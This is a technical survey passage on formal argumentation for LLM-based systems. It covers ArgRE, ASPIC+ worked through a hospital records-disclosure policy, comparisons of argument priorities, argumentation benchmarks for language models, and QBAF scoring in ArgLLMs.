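ArgRE is a system for negotiating software requirements. Five model agents, each responsible for a goal such as safety, efficiency or low energy use, argue in pairs over what a planned system must do. A language model picks out the proposals, critiques and refinements from the transcript, and fixed patterns determine which of them attack which. A critique attacks the proposal it rejects. A refinement attacks both the proposal it replaces and the critique it answers. The model could also add attacks between separate negotiations, but the researchers set the confidence threshold so high that it added none.

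Cheng and colleagues ran five projects three times each. They compared ArgRE with a version that had no graph and merged the requirements using priority weights. The table gives compliance coverage, the share of relevant clauses in industry standards that a language model judged to be satisfied by at least one accepted requirement.

| Method | Negotiation in pairs | With mutual attacks added |
|---|---|---|
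| Merging without a graph | 98.2% | Not reported |
| Grounded semantics | 84.7% | 78.3% |
| Preferred semantics | 84.7% | 86.2% |

Negotiation in pairs produced graphs without cycles, so grounded and preferred semantics accepted the same arguments. The researchers then added a round in which agents from different pairs criticised each other's accepted proposals, which created mutual attacks. Grounded semantics accepted neither side of these conflicts and left them for human review. The preferred version used priority weights to choose a side, so its higher coverage comes partly from those weights.

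Both formal versions did worse than merging without a graph, although with only 15 paired runs the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Coverage scores also tend to be higher for a method that keeps more requirements, whether or not they fit together. Still, Cheng and colleagues identify a real cause for most of the gap. When a refinement replaces a proposal without restating all of it, the omitted parts are lost. An attack in Dung's framework removes the whole argument, including anything in it that nobody disputed. A policy argument that makes several points could lose undisputed ones in the same way.

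Their worked example shows a different problem. For a self-driving car, the safety agent proposed allowing 500 milliseconds to verify sensor data. The efficiency agent objected that the car has to replan within 30 milliseconds. The safety agent replaced its proposal with a two-stage design, and then with a final design that the efficiency agent accepted. In the graph, the final design attacks the two-stage design but not the original proposal, and the efficiency agent's acceptance defeats its first objection. Both attackers of the 500-millisecond proposal are now defeated, so the grounded extension contains that proposal alongside the final design. Cheng and colleagues defend this as a record of the original intent, which a later stage merges into the final design, but the caption of their diagram leaves the old proposal out.

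Successive editions of a policy could cause the same trouble. If edition 3 attacks edition 2, and edition 2 attacks edition 1, then edition 3 reinstates edition 1. United States federal law prevents the equivalent result for statutes, since repealing a repeal does not by itself revive the original law. To avoid reinstating edition 1, a graph needs an attack from the newest edition to every earlier one.

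Three raters scored ArgRE's justifications higher, at 4.32 out of 5 against 3.07 for the version without a graph. This is not surprising, because they saw ArgRE's graph and traces but only the final list of requirements for the other version. The raters agreed with each other only weakly (Krippendorff's α was 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement). On average, only 40.9% of the accepted requirements had a complete trace back to the original proposal.

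Fixed patterns determined the attacks in ArgRE's main tests, whereas *Rashomon Memory* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) used a language model to choose them. The system gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 three roles at a firm, covering client relationships, risk and finance. Each role keeps its own notes on the same events, answers questions from those notes, and may attack another role's answer as misleading. The grounded extension then determines which answers the user sees as the main response.

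Sadowski and Chudziak asked four questions, which produced two, zero, three and six attacks. The question that produced six, the maximum among three answers, was how to prepare for a client's quarterly review. The grounded extension was empty, each of the three preferred extensions contained a single answer, and the system reported to the user that the roles disagreed.

That is a sensible response if the answers exclude one another. Two of the roles did clash over whether to bring up a discount that broke company policy. But the three main recommendations were to repair the relationship, fix the compliance problems and recover the profit margin, and a team could probably work on all three. The graph doesn't distinguish a real conflict from a difference in emphasis that the model has recorded as an attack. The prompt told each role to attack only for a genuine reason. Sadowski and Chudziak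 saw no indiscriminate attacking, but they don't guarantee that it won't happen or claim that the system works better than simpler ones. In a policy debate, a side that gains from an undecided result would have a motive to attack everything.

A graph can also have too few attacks to be useful. In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) had a model look for contradictions among passages retrieved to check a claim. The more credible passage in each contradiction attacked the less credible one. With ten passages per claim, the grounded extension contained every passage, and so ruled nothing out, in 73% to 94% of cases, depending on the dataset.

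### What an arrow leaves out

Prakken and de Winter object to drawing such graphs directly from examples in ordinary language, because an arrow does not show why one argument attacks another. In one of their examples, Tom wants to go on a hike, and Ben says the clouds mean rain, so they should cancel. Tom replies that the clouds are only morning mist and the day will be sunny. Dan says the clouds are not mist but won't grow, so it will stay dry and the hike can go ahead.

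Earlier researchers had drawn this as a chain, in which Dan attacks Tom's reply, Tom's reply attacks Ben, and Ben attacks Tom's original plan. In that graph Ben's argument stands and the hike is off, even though Dan argued for going. They concluded that Dung's frameworks needed a separate relation of support. Prakken and de Winter instead wrote out the premises and rules behind each argument. This showed that Ben and Dan disagree about whether it will rain, a conflict the earlier researchers had mistakenly left out of their graph. Once the graph includes it, whether to hike is undecided, which fits the conversation.

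Defenders of abstraction reply that the theory is so general because it leaves out detail. Dung showed that the same definitions cover several earlier logics of defeasible reasoning and parts of game theory. The retrospective on his paper uses the same graph for debates about a drug, vaccination and vegetarianism, on the grounds that the attacks alone determine which arguments to accept.

Those examples also show the danger that a debatable choice of arrow direction can decide the outcome. In the drug debate, one arrow runs from the argument that a clinical trial had too little evidence to an argument that relies on the trial, and that attack clearly goes one way. In the vegetarian debate, the corresponding arrow runs from "animals have rights, so we should not eat them" to "a vegetarian diet can cause health problems, so we should not adopt one". These arguments have incompatible conclusions,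 so the attack could just as well go both ways. If nobody had answered the animal rights argument, a one-way arrow would make it win, while a two-way arrow would leave the debate undecided.

A better reply is that Dung's theory was meant to cover only part of the process. Baroni and colleagues divide that process into three steps: building the arguments and attacks from a body of knowledge, working out which arguments to accept, and drawing the conclusions. Dung's semantics covers the second step, and they call it an oversimplification to treat the theory as self-sufficient. Prakken and de Winter accept that abstract frameworks are useful when combined with an account of what the arguments contain and why they attack each other. *An abstract and structured account of dialectical argument strength* (Prakken, 2024) still begins with an abstract model, though one designed to avoid overly restrictive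 assumptions about the arguments.

For the hospital, such an account would record that C attacks B because Rule 3 cancels an exemption when the approval is over a year old. If the researcher produces a newer approval, the system can detect that C no longer has a factual basis. With only an arrow from C to B, someone would have to work out again why C attacks B.

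## Rules, exceptions and priorities inside an argument

ASPIC+ builds arguments from premises and rules, so it records the reason for each attack. The user supplies the premises and rules, and the system constructs every argument they allow, identifies which ones conflict, and evaluates the resulting graph using Dung's semantics. It grew out of a European research project that ran from 2004 to 2007. Modgil and Prakken (2013), in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, call it a framework for specifying systems because it lets the user choose the logical language, the rules and the way of comparing arguments; some of these choices can reverse a ruling.

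### Encoding the patient records

Premises in ASPIC+ are either axioms, which are certain and cannot be attacked, or ordinary premises, which can be. Strict rules are written with → and defeasible rules with ⇒. Each defeasible rule has a name, so another rule can have the conclusion that the named rule does not apply.

Suppose the hospital treats the disclosure itself and the contents of the records as axioms, since it can check both. The approval and its date come from a letter that the researcher supplied, so they are ordinary premises. The policy then becomes five rules:

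| Name | Rule | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| d0 | The assistant discloses records ⇒ the disclosure complies | What the policy does not forbid is allowed |
| d1 | The records identify patients ⇒ the disclosure does not comply | Rule 1 |
| d2 | The researcher has ethics approval ⇒ d1 does not apply | Rule 2 |
| s1 | The approval is fourteen months old → the approval is over a year old | Arithmetic |
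| d3 | The approval is over a year old ⇒ d2 does not apply | Rule 3 |

An argument is a tree with premises at the bottom and a rule at each step up. K applies d0, A applies d1, and B applies d2, each to a single premise. C has two steps. First, s1 leads from fourteen months to "over a year", and then d3 leads from there to the conclusion that d2 does not apply. Any part of an argument that is itself an argument is a sub-argument, including a single premise.

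### Attacks and defeats

ASPIC+ derives the attacks by comparing the final conclusion of one argument with the vulnerable parts of another:

- X *undermines* Y if X's conclusion contradicts an ordinary premise of Y.
- X *rebuts* Y if X's conclusion contradicts the conclusion of a defeasible rule used anywhere in Y.
- X *undercuts* Y if X concludes that a defeasible rule used in Y does not apply.

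Nothing can attack an axiom, a strict rule or the conclusion of a strict rule. Anyone who doubts such a conclusion has to attack something it rests on.

In the hospital case, C undercuts B and B undercuts A, as in the earlier graph. But A and K rebut each other, since A concludes that the disclosure does not comply and K concludes that it does. The earlier graph had an arrow from A to K and none back, which was right only because a prohibition outranks the default permission. In ASPIC+ the hospital has to state that priority by ranking d0 below d1. If it doesn't, A and K defeat each other, and the grounded extension leaves the ruling undecided even though C has defeated the exemption.

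To illustrate undermining, suppose also that the ethics board tells the hospital that it never approved the study. This statement contradicts B's premise, so each undermines the other. If the hospital ranks the board's word above the researcher's, the board's statement prevails and B loses its premise.

A *defeat* is an attack that succeeds, and Dung's semantics then runs on the defeats. With X ≺ Y′ meaning that X is strictly weaker than Y′, the definition is:

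X defeats Y if X undercuts Y, or if X rebuts or undermines Y at a sub-argument Y′ and X ⊀ Y′

When ASPIC+ uses preferences to decide whether an attack succeeds, it compares the attacking argument with the sub-argument under attack, not with the whole argument. *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (Modgil and Prakken, 2018) discusses an example that shows why this matters. An expert argues that a violin is a Stradivarius and therefore expensive, and a three-year-old says that it is not a Stradivarius. Suppose a program treats each argument as a single unit with one strength. The child's argument attacks the expert's but is too weak to defeat it. The expert's argument concludes that the violin is expensive, which doesn't contradict the child, so it doesn't attack the child's argument. The program therefore accepts both arguments, even though they contradict each other about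 whether the violin is a Stradivarius. In ASPIC+, the expert's sub-argument that the violin is a Stradivarius attacks the child's argument and defeats it. A hybrid system in which a language model scores whole arguments and discards the weaker attacks could easily make the mistake of accepting both.

An undercut succeeds regardless of the relative strength of the arguments. In the standard example, from the philosopher John Pollock, an object looks red under a red light. The light removes the reason for concluding that the object is red, but it is not evidence that the object is some other colour. Modgil and Prakken argue that an undercutter already expresses a preference for not drawing the inference, so ranking the rule above its undercutter would contradict that preference.

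An exemption written as an undercutter lifts the prohibition no matter how highly the hospital ranks it. If the hospital wants a prohibition that no exemption can lift, it has to make the rule strict, like the "hard deny" rules for Claude Code. It could also write the exemption as a competing permission, which would rebut the prohibition instead of undercutting it, so the ranking would decide which one applies.

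### When accepted conclusions fit together

Dung's theory cannot guarantee that accepted arguments have compatible conclusions, because it has no conclusions in it. In 2007 Caminada and Amgoud proposed a set of requirements, known as rationality postulates, for systems that do:

- Whoever accepts an argument also accepts its sub-arguments.
- Whatever follows by strict rules from accepted conclusions is itself an accepted conclusion.
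- No two accepted conclusions contradict each other.
- Nothing that follows from them by strict rules creates a contradiction either.

Modgil and Prakken prove that ASPIC+ satisfies all four under grounded, preferred and stable semantics, subject to some conditions. The axioms must be consistent. The method of comparing arguments must be reasonable in a technical sense, which implies, for instance, that adding only strict steps and axioms to an argument makes it neither weaker nor stronger. The strict rules must also be closed under transposition, which for a rule with one condition means that if P → Q is a strict rule, ¬Q → ¬P must be one too.

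A reversal is easy to leave out, and the result can be absurd. Suppose the hospital's policy has a strict rule that an anonymous record does not identify a patient. One argument is that a record carries no name, so it is anonymous and therefore does not identify a patient. A rival argument is that the record includes a birth date, a postcode and a rare diagnosis, so it does identify a patient. The hospital ranks the rival's rule higher, so the first argument attacks the rival but is too weak to defeat it. The rival can't attack back, because the conclusion it contradicts comes from a strict rule. Both arguments stand, so the hospital has to accept that the record both does and does not identify a patient.

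The missing reversal is the rule that a record identifying a patient is not anonymous. Once the hospital adds it, the rival argument can conclude "not anonymous", which rebuts the weak step from having no name to being anonymous. This defeats the first argument and removes the contradiction. A program can add reversals automatically, so a language model drafting the rules doesn't have to include them. The postulates do not detect missing policy rules, though. An encoding without Rule 3 would satisfy all four and still approve the hospital's disclosure.

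Some logicians prefer to make every rule deductive and add a premise that the case is normal, so that all attacks become attacks on premises. Assumption-based argumentation works along these lines, using only strict rules and directing every attack at an assumption. Modgil and Prakken answer that deductive versions of everyday rules are prone to counterintuitive results and that people do jump to conclusions they may have to withdraw. Such results can arise when a strict rule is reversed. If "identifying records must not be disclosed in a normal case" were a strict rule, then someone who had shown that a disclosure was permitted and the case was normal could conclude that the records identify nobody. Defeasible rules in ASPIC+ cannot be reversed in this way. Defeasible logic programming also combines strict and defeasible rules, but it answers a query by building a tree of arguments and counterarguments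 instead of computing an extension.

### Last link or weakest link

Policies usually rank rules, whereas ASPIC+ has to compare arguments, which may contain several rules each. Suppose that the researcher's approval has lapsed and that an unsigned email says the ethics board has renewed it. Three defeasible rules apply, and the hospital ranks them r1 < r2 < r3:

- r1: An unsigned email reports a renewal ⇒ the approval is current.
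- r2: The records are sensitive ⇒ the assistant may not disclose them.
- r3: The approval is current ⇒ the assistant may disclose the records.

Argument M chains r1 and r3 to conclude that the assistant may disclose the records, while argument N uses r2 to conclude that it may not. The premises are axioms, since nobody doubts that the email exists or that the records are sensitive. M and N rebut each other, so the ruling depends on which argument is stronger.

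*Last-link* comparison uses only the last defeasible rule in each argument, which is r3 in M and r2 in N. Because r3 ranks higher, M wins and the assistant may disclose the records.

*Weakest-link* comparison considers all the defeasible rules in each argument, here {r1, r3} for M and {r2} for N. There are two common ways to compare these sets. Under the *elitist* ordering, a set is weaker if at least one of its members ranks below every member of the other set. M is then weaker, because r1 ranks below r2, and the assistant may not disclose the records. Under the *democratic* ordering, a set is weaker if each of its members ranks below some member of the other set. N is then weaker, because r2 ranks below r3, and the assistant may disclose the records.

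| Comparison | Rules compared (M against N) | Elitist ordering | Democratic ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-link | {r3} against {r2} | Disclose | Disclose |
| Weakest-link | {r1, r3} against {r2} | Do not disclose | Disclose |

Another outcome is possible if the email and the sensitivity of the records are ordinary premises of equal rank. Under weakest-link comparison, M would then be weaker only if both its rules and its premises were weaker. Because the premises rank equally, neither argument is weaker, so the two defeat each other and the ruling is undecided.

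Modgil and Prakken give two examples that have this structure but intuitively opposite answers. In the first, a library may deny access to people who misbehave, snoring counts as misbehaviour, and professors may not be denied access. A professor snores. Some researchers favour last-link comparison here, because the conflict is between the two rules about access, and the rule that snoring is misbehaviour is irrelevant to it. In the second, someone born in Scotland is probably Scottish and so probably likes whisky, but the same person is a fitness enthusiast and so probably doesn't. Weakest-link comparison seems better here, because each uncertain step should weaken the conclusion.

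The email case mixes the two kinds of rule. r2 and r3 are norms, as in the library example, while r1 is a generalisation about evidence, as in the whisky example, and a poor one. With last-link comparison, anyone who wants the records needs only very weak evidence that a high-ranking permission applies. With weakest-link comparison and the elitist ordering, a small doubt about the facts can make an argument from the policy's most important rule lose. Logic doesn't settle which risk is worse, so the priority principle is a policy choice that the hospital should write down alongside its rules.

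TOAST, an online program for ASPIC+, lets the user choose between last-link and weakest-link comparison. *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ Under Incomplete Information* uses last-link comparison with grounded semantics, a combination motivated by applications in criminal investigation at the Netherlands Police. It also studies whether further information could still change a result. A judge could use the answer to decide when to stop asking for facts. Finding the answer is coNP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every large case.

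The hospital could also avoid the problem here by adding a rule that an unsigned email does not establish a renewal. The new rule undercuts r1, so M is defeated under every method of comparison. It is also easier for readers of the policy to understand than a choice between elitist and democratic orderings.

Last-link comparison always ranks an argument with defeasible rules below one without any, which favours bare premises because they contain no rules. Suppose a system records "the researcher has ethics approval" as a premise because the researcher said so. Someone then argues that the board's register is normally complete and does not list the researcher, so there is no approval. This argument uses a defeasible rule, so it cannot defeat the premise, even though the premise rests only on the researcher's word. The system could instead record only that the researcher claims to have approval,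 and derive the approval by a defeasible rule that such claims are normally true. The objection could then rebut that conclusion without automatically being the weaker argument. A language model that extracts premises from a debate would need to distinguish between a fact and someone's claim of it every time.

### Can language models do the reasoning unaided?

A separate program would be unnecessary if models could apply these definitions reliably. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025) tests the simplest part of the task, deciding whether an argument stands when the attacks are already known. Its puzzles ask whether to believe a witness, given that witnesses are credible unless someone testifies that they are lying. In one, Alice says that the train is late, Bob and Charlie each say that Alice is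 lying, and Dan says that Charlie is lying. Nobody disputes Bob's testimony, so Alice should not be believed. A program generates the graph, computes the answer, and fills in varied names and statements, so a model can't succeed by remembering published questions.

With chains of up to 25 witnesses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 77.3% of the puzzles correctly and GPT-4o 72.3%, while GPT-4o mini scored 54.4%, close to chance. The reasoning model o1-preview solved all 75 chains it received. Branching graphs were harder. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 86.8% on them, but always answering "no" would have scored 91%. Steging and colleagues gave o1-preview 262 branching puzzles that Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o had got wrong. It solved 91.6%, and in all 22 of its mistakes it accepted a witness it should have rejected.

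GPT-4o's accuracy on the branching puzzles also rose from 51.8% to 75.4% when the researchers shuffled the statements. It seems to have taken the first statement it read as given, and in the original order that was always the one in question. These models date from 2024 and are well behind current ones, but a judge model that did the same would favour the side that opened the debate.

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) gives newer models a much harder test, with premises, rules and priorities in ASPIC+ itself. The benchmark has 1,440 problems divided equally among twelve tasks. Six are analytical, such as determining which claims stand, predicting how an update changes their status, and finding where the support for a rejected claim fails and which arguments are responsible. The other six ask the model to change the theory, for example by adding rules or premises that make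 an accepted claim fall. An ASPIC+ program checks every answer. Deveci and colleagues compared that program with an independently written one, and the two agreed on the status of every claim.

They tested 18 models. The table gives the percentage of problems that six of them solved completely, each at its best reasoning setting.

| Model | All problems | Last-link | Weakest-link |
|---|---|---|---|
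| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% | 92.9% | 71.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.9% | 70.8% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.0% | 50.7% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 39.3% | 50.1% | 28.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29.0% | 35.4% | 22.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 21.2% | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The last row is relevant to CourtGuard, whose main tests used GPT-OSS-20B as attacker, defender and judge. A courtroom debate in ordinary language is a different task, with mostly simpler arguments, but the result gives little reason to trust that model to keep track of which arguments have been answered.

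Even Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best model, completed only 57.5% of the defeat diagnoses. Its average partial score on that task was 93.6 out of 100, so its failed answers usually contained most of the explanation. Someone who only wants to know the ruling might not mind these errors, but an auditor asking why a claim failed could receive an incomplete answer or blame the wrong argument. Across the 20 model configurations in the benchmark, only 6 of 11,671 failed answers to the analytical tasks were correct but wrongly formatted.

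The gap between last-link and weakest-link scores is harder to interpret, because the two principles were tested on different problems. One task asks the model to add priorities that produce a required result. In its weakest-link version, every problem needs a priority between premises, and no model solved more than 16 of the 60. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed about 203 problems under weakest-link and about 51 under last-link, and at least 44 of its weakest-link failures came from this task. On defeat diagnosis, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 73.3% under weakest-link and only 28.3% under last-link. A small Qwen model given the same theories under both principles did better under last-link, though for one of the two sets of theories the difference could be chance. So weakest-link reasoning is probably somewhat harder for models, but not by the 21 points in the headline comparison.

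Deveci and colleagues did not test Anthropic's Claude models or OpenAI's proprietary GPT models, so the best current performance may well be higher than 82.4%. Performance on real policies could also be better or worse, because almost all the problems are symbolic. Real policies are harder to interpret, but they let a model draw on everyday knowledge that can help it work out what an exception is for.

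The checking program can also train models. Deveci and colleagues used it to reward Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, for correct answers to newly generated problems. The model's success rate on unseen problems rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. Most of the gain came on tasks that involved changing a theory to produce a required result, where success rose from 24.4% to 80.0%. On the analytical tasks, it rose only from 16.4% to 26.6%.

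In a debate, the debaters look for moves that defeat a claim, and the judge works out which claims stand. Training of this kind might therefore improve debaters faster than judges, which would be a problem if a model also does the judging. Deveci and colleagues trained one model once, so the pattern may not generalize. They also gave partial credit on only four of the analytical tasks.

The benefits outside the benchmark were small. Accuracy rose by one or two points on three tests of defeasible reasoning in ordinary language. A fourth test checks whether a model revises its conclusion when new evidence calls for it, and the model almost never did so before or after training. It also lost two points on a set of 440 yes-or-no questions about non-monotonic reasoning, with larger losses on some questions about exceptions and priorities, although it had been trained on both in symbolic form.

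### Leaving the conflicts to a program

Ordinary software can compute the outcome of an ASPIC+ theory without error and, with last-link comparison and grounded semantics, quickly even for large theories. There is little reason to have a language model imitate the calculation when it could call the program. LLM-ASPIC+, which Fang and colleagues presented at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2025, divides the work this way. According to Deveci and colleagues, the language model grounds the rules in the case and draws the inferences, and an ASPIC+ component then resolves the conflicts. In the hospital case, the model would conclude from Rule 1 that the disclosure does not comply and from Rule 2 that the prohibition does not apply, and the program would determine which conclusion survives.

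Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, use a language model to translate a problem into answer set programming, a form of logic programming that is based on stable semantics and can represent defaults and exceptions. A solver then does all the reasoning and returns structured feedback, which the model uses to correct its translation. This feedback can reveal a program that does not run or has no solution. It is less likely to reveal a well-formed rule that misstates the policy, and such errors are the main risk in any design that relies on a translation.

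*LOGicalThought* (2025) describes a more cautious division of work. The system extracts a logic program of defeasible rules and facts from a long guideline, along with a graph of the relationships in the text, and gives both to the language model as context. This makes the exceptions easier for the model to follow and lets it use its own judgment where the translation is crude. But because the model also gives the final answer, it can contradict a correct analysis, as CourtGuard's judge can.

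## Arguments with numerical strength

In ASPIC+, an attack either succeeds or fails, so an argument that barely loses is treated the same as one that loses badly. A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF) captures the difference by giving each argument a numerical strength. It is "bipolar" because arguments can support one another as well as attack. *How Many Properties Do We Need for Gradual Argumentation?* (Baroni, Rago and Toni, 2018) defines a QBAF as a set of arguments, a set of attacks, a set of supports, and a function that assigns each argument a base score, which is its strength before its attackers and supporters are counted. A *gradual semantics* is a rule that computes the final strengths from these components. Base scores and final strengths usually lie between 0 and 1.

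### The DF-QuAD rule

Systems built on language models often use DF-QuAD. *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates* (Rago, Toni and colleagues, 2016) introduced it for decisions in fields such as engineering. DF-QuAD removes the sudden jumps of an earlier rule, under which an option with very strong attackers and no supporters could go from a strength of 0 to a fairly high value when someone added one very weak supporter.

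It first combines the attackers. If their final strengths are v₁ to vₙ, their combined strength is

att = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ)

The supporters combine in the same way into a number sup, and either number is 0 if there is nothing to combine. For an argument with base score b, the final strength is then

- b − b × (att − sup), if att is at least as large as sup;
- b + (1 − b) × (sup − att), if sup is larger.

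If the attackers' combined strength is 0.3 greater than the supporters', the argument's strength moves 30% of the way from its base score to 0. If the supporters' is 0.3 greater, it moves 30% of the way to 1. Two attackers of strength 0.5 have the same effect as one of strength 0.75. In a graph without cycles, a program can start with the arguments that nothing attacks or supports and work towards the ruling in a single pass.

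The formula for att also gives the probability that at least one of several independent events happens, but that doesn't make the results probabilities. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance*, a 2026 paper on a system that uses QBAFs to review automatically generated descriptions of data, calls its strengths "comparison scores, not calibrated probabilities". Its rule gives an isolated argument with a base score of 0 a strength of 0.50, so 0.50 means something quite different there than it does under DF-QuAD.

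### The patient records in numbers

Suppose the four arguments about the hospital's disclosure have these base scores: 0.5 for K (the disclosure complies), 0.8 for A (the records identify patients), 0.9 for B (the researcher has ethics approval) and 0.7 for C (the approval has lapsed). The disclosure counts as compliant if K's final strength is above 0.5. A attacks K and C attacks B, as before, but a QBAF also allows supports, so B can either support K or attack A.

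C reduces B's strength from 0.9 to 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.27. If B is treated as a support for K, then K has an attacker of strength 0.8 and a supporter of strength 0.27. K's strength falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.27) = 0.235, so the disclosure does not comply. If the approval were current, C would be absent and B would keep its strength of 0.9. K's strength would rise to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.55, and the disclosure would comply.

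If we now treat B as an attack on A and leave out C, B reduces A to 0.08 and K falls slightly, to 0.46. The disclosure does not comply, although the facts and scores are the same and the exemption has almost cancelled the prohibition.

| | B supports K | B attacks A |
|---|---|---|
| Approval lapsed (C present) | 0.235, does not comply | 0.208, does not comply |
| Approval current (C absent) | 0.55, complies | 0.46, does not comply |

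The reason is that attacks alone can never raise an argument above its base score. Defeating A only stops it from lowering K's score. With a base score of 0.5 and no supporters, K could never rise above 0.5, so no disclosure could comply, however good the researcher's paperwork.

Drawing the exemption as a support fixes this example but misrepresents the policy, because ethics approval only removes a reason to withhold records and doesn't provide a reason to disclose them. If A and B are both certain, with scores of 1, they cancel out and K stays at 0.5, so the exemption fails to lift the prohibition. If A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.8, K drops to 0.45 and the assistant refuses a researcher with valid approval.

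A better repair is to keep B as an attack on A and raise K's base score, which makes sense if the policy permits whatever it doesn't forbid. With K at 0.8, the result is 0.74 with a current approval and 0.33 with a lapsed one. Any base score for K above about 0.54 gives the right ruling in both cases. If all four base scores are 1, every strength is 0 or 1 and the rulings match those from Dung's grounded extension.

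### How much depends on the scores

With B as a support, K exceeds 0.5 only if B's final score is above A's 0.8. That requires 0.9 × (1 − c) > 0.8, where c is C's base score, so the ruling flips if c is below about 0.11. This margin looks comfortable, since few readers would rate a plainly lapsed approval that low.

But the margin depends on the semantics. Another common rule, quadratic energy, adds up the strengths of the supporters, subtracts those of the attackers, and dampens small differences. It gives the same two rulings, but K's final strength is 0.48 with the lapsed approval and 0.505 with the current one, and under this rule the ruling flips when C scores below about 0.35. If a model gave C a score of 0.2, the disclosure would be forbidden under DF-QuAD but allowed under quadratic energy.

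*Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) compares four rules for calculating an argument's strength. In its small example graph, a claim starts at 0.5 and has one strong attacker and two weak supporters. DF-QuAD puts the claim at 0.19, quadratic energy at 0.37 and a third rule at 0.41. The paper reports 0.62 for the fourth rule, which would mean the claim gained strength, but the formula it gives for that rule yields about 0.35. Using the formula's value, all four rules weaken the claim, though by different amounts.

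A designer could avoid inventing numbers by asking people only to rank the arguments. Civit, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation*, propose functions that turn such a ranking into base scores. In their example, a robot must choose whether to feed a patient quickly or slowly. When every argument has a base score of 0.5, the robot feeds quickly, because that option ends up with 0.505 and feeding slowly with 0.5. Giving the safety arguments higher base scores makes it feed slowly, by 0.54 to 0.45.

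A ranking still doesn't determine how far apart the scores should be. The hospital scores rank B above A and A above C. Civit and colleagues use 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 as one spacing for three ranks. With those scores and B as a support, K is 0.655, and the disclosure with the lapsed approval complies. The ranking is the same, but C is now too weak to change the result.

### ArgLLMs

The best-known method for having a language model supply both the arguments and the scores is ArgLLMs, short for argumentative large language models. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, presented it at the AAAI conference in 2025. They wanted decisions that people could trace and dispute, and tested the method on whether factual claims were true. It had four stages:

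1. The model wrote one argument for the claim and one against it. In a deeper version, it then wrote one for and one against each of those, making seven arguments including the claim.
2. The same model gave each argument a confidence score from 0% to 100%, which became its base score. The claim itself either started at a neutral 0.5 or received a score from the model too.
3. DF-QuAD computed the claim's final strength.
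4. The system labelled the claim true if its strength was above 0.5. The researchers chose this threshold without tuning it.

The paper's opening example tests the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The supporting argument scored 0.85, the attacking argument scored 0.70, and the claim's final score was 0.75. Under DF-QuAD, these scores imply that the claim started at about 0.71. Most of the final score therefore came from the model's initial score for the claim, and the two arguments together added only about 0.04.

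The results fit that pattern. The table shows accuracy for some of the models with one argument on each side. Each test had 500 claims, half of them true.

| Claims | Model | Direct question | Chain of thought | ArgLLM, claim starts at 0.5 | ArgLLM, model scores the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | Mixtral | 77% | 76% | 72% | 81% |
| Common misconceptions | GPT-4o mini | 78% | 79% | 74% | 81% |
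| Common misconceptions | Gemma 2 9B | 78% | 78% | 68% | 73% |
| Multi-step reasoning | GPT-4o mini | 77% | 75% | 66% | 74% |
| Medicine | GPT-3.5-turbo | 67% | 67% | 56% | 57% |
| Medicine | GPT-4o | 85% | 85% | 74% | 83% |

Freedman and colleagues concluded that ArgLLMs performed comparably to ordinary prompting. That is fair for the version in which the model also scored the claim. Across all 22 combinations of model and dataset, this version did better than asking the model directly in 8, the same in 4 and worse in 10, mostly by margins small enough to be due to chance. When the claim's starting score was set to 0.5, so that only the arguments affected the result, the method did worse than asking directly in 21 of the 22.

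An even closer comparison uses only the model's stated confidence in the claim. Adding the two arguments to that confidence raised accuracy in 10 combinations, lowered it in 6 and left it unchanged in 6. All these models are now old, and the method has since had mixed results against direct prompting in other tests.

The shape of the tree also limits its use for policy rulings. With one argument on each side, the hospital case would probably produce A against the claim and B for it, leaving no place for C. K would then finish at 0.55 and the disclosure would comply, unless the model accounted for the date and scored B low as a result. The deeper version has room for C, but depth made no consistent difference in the tests. Even for attacks, the prompt for generating arguments mistakenly included an instruction to answer only if the claim had some chance of being true, which could discourage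 attacks on plainly false claims. A later study corrected the prompt.

### What a base score measures

In the literature, a base score can represent many different things. Amgoud, Ben-Naim and colleagues, in *Acceptability Semantics for Weighted Argumentation Frameworks*, list an argument's probability, the certainty of its premises, the votes it has received, the importance of the value it promotes and the trustworthiness of its source. An argument can score high on one of these and low on another. The remark that the ethics board would surely renew the researcher's approval may well be true and come from a trustworthy colleague, but it has no bearing on Rule 3.

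The ArgLLMs prompt combines several of these meanings in one number. It has the model rate its confidence that the argument "presents a compelling case", considering both how well the argument supports or refutes its target and whether the argument is accurate and truthful. The prompt defines 100% as "definitely valid". A model could reasonably give the remark about renewal a high score because it is true, or a low one because it has little relevance. The word "compelling" could also lead the model to score persuasive writing higher.

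*MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) has a separate model choose one of seven labels for each argument, based on its relevance, factuality and ambiguity, and then converts the label to a number. A separate model is less likely to favour an argument than the model that wrote it, but its score still combines all three qualities. In one version of their method, Han and colleagues score the argument and its link to the target separately, then multiply the two scores. If the remark about renewal scores 0.9 for validity and 0.1 for its link to the ruling, it contributes only 0.09. A reader who disagrees with that result can see which of the two scores to dispute.

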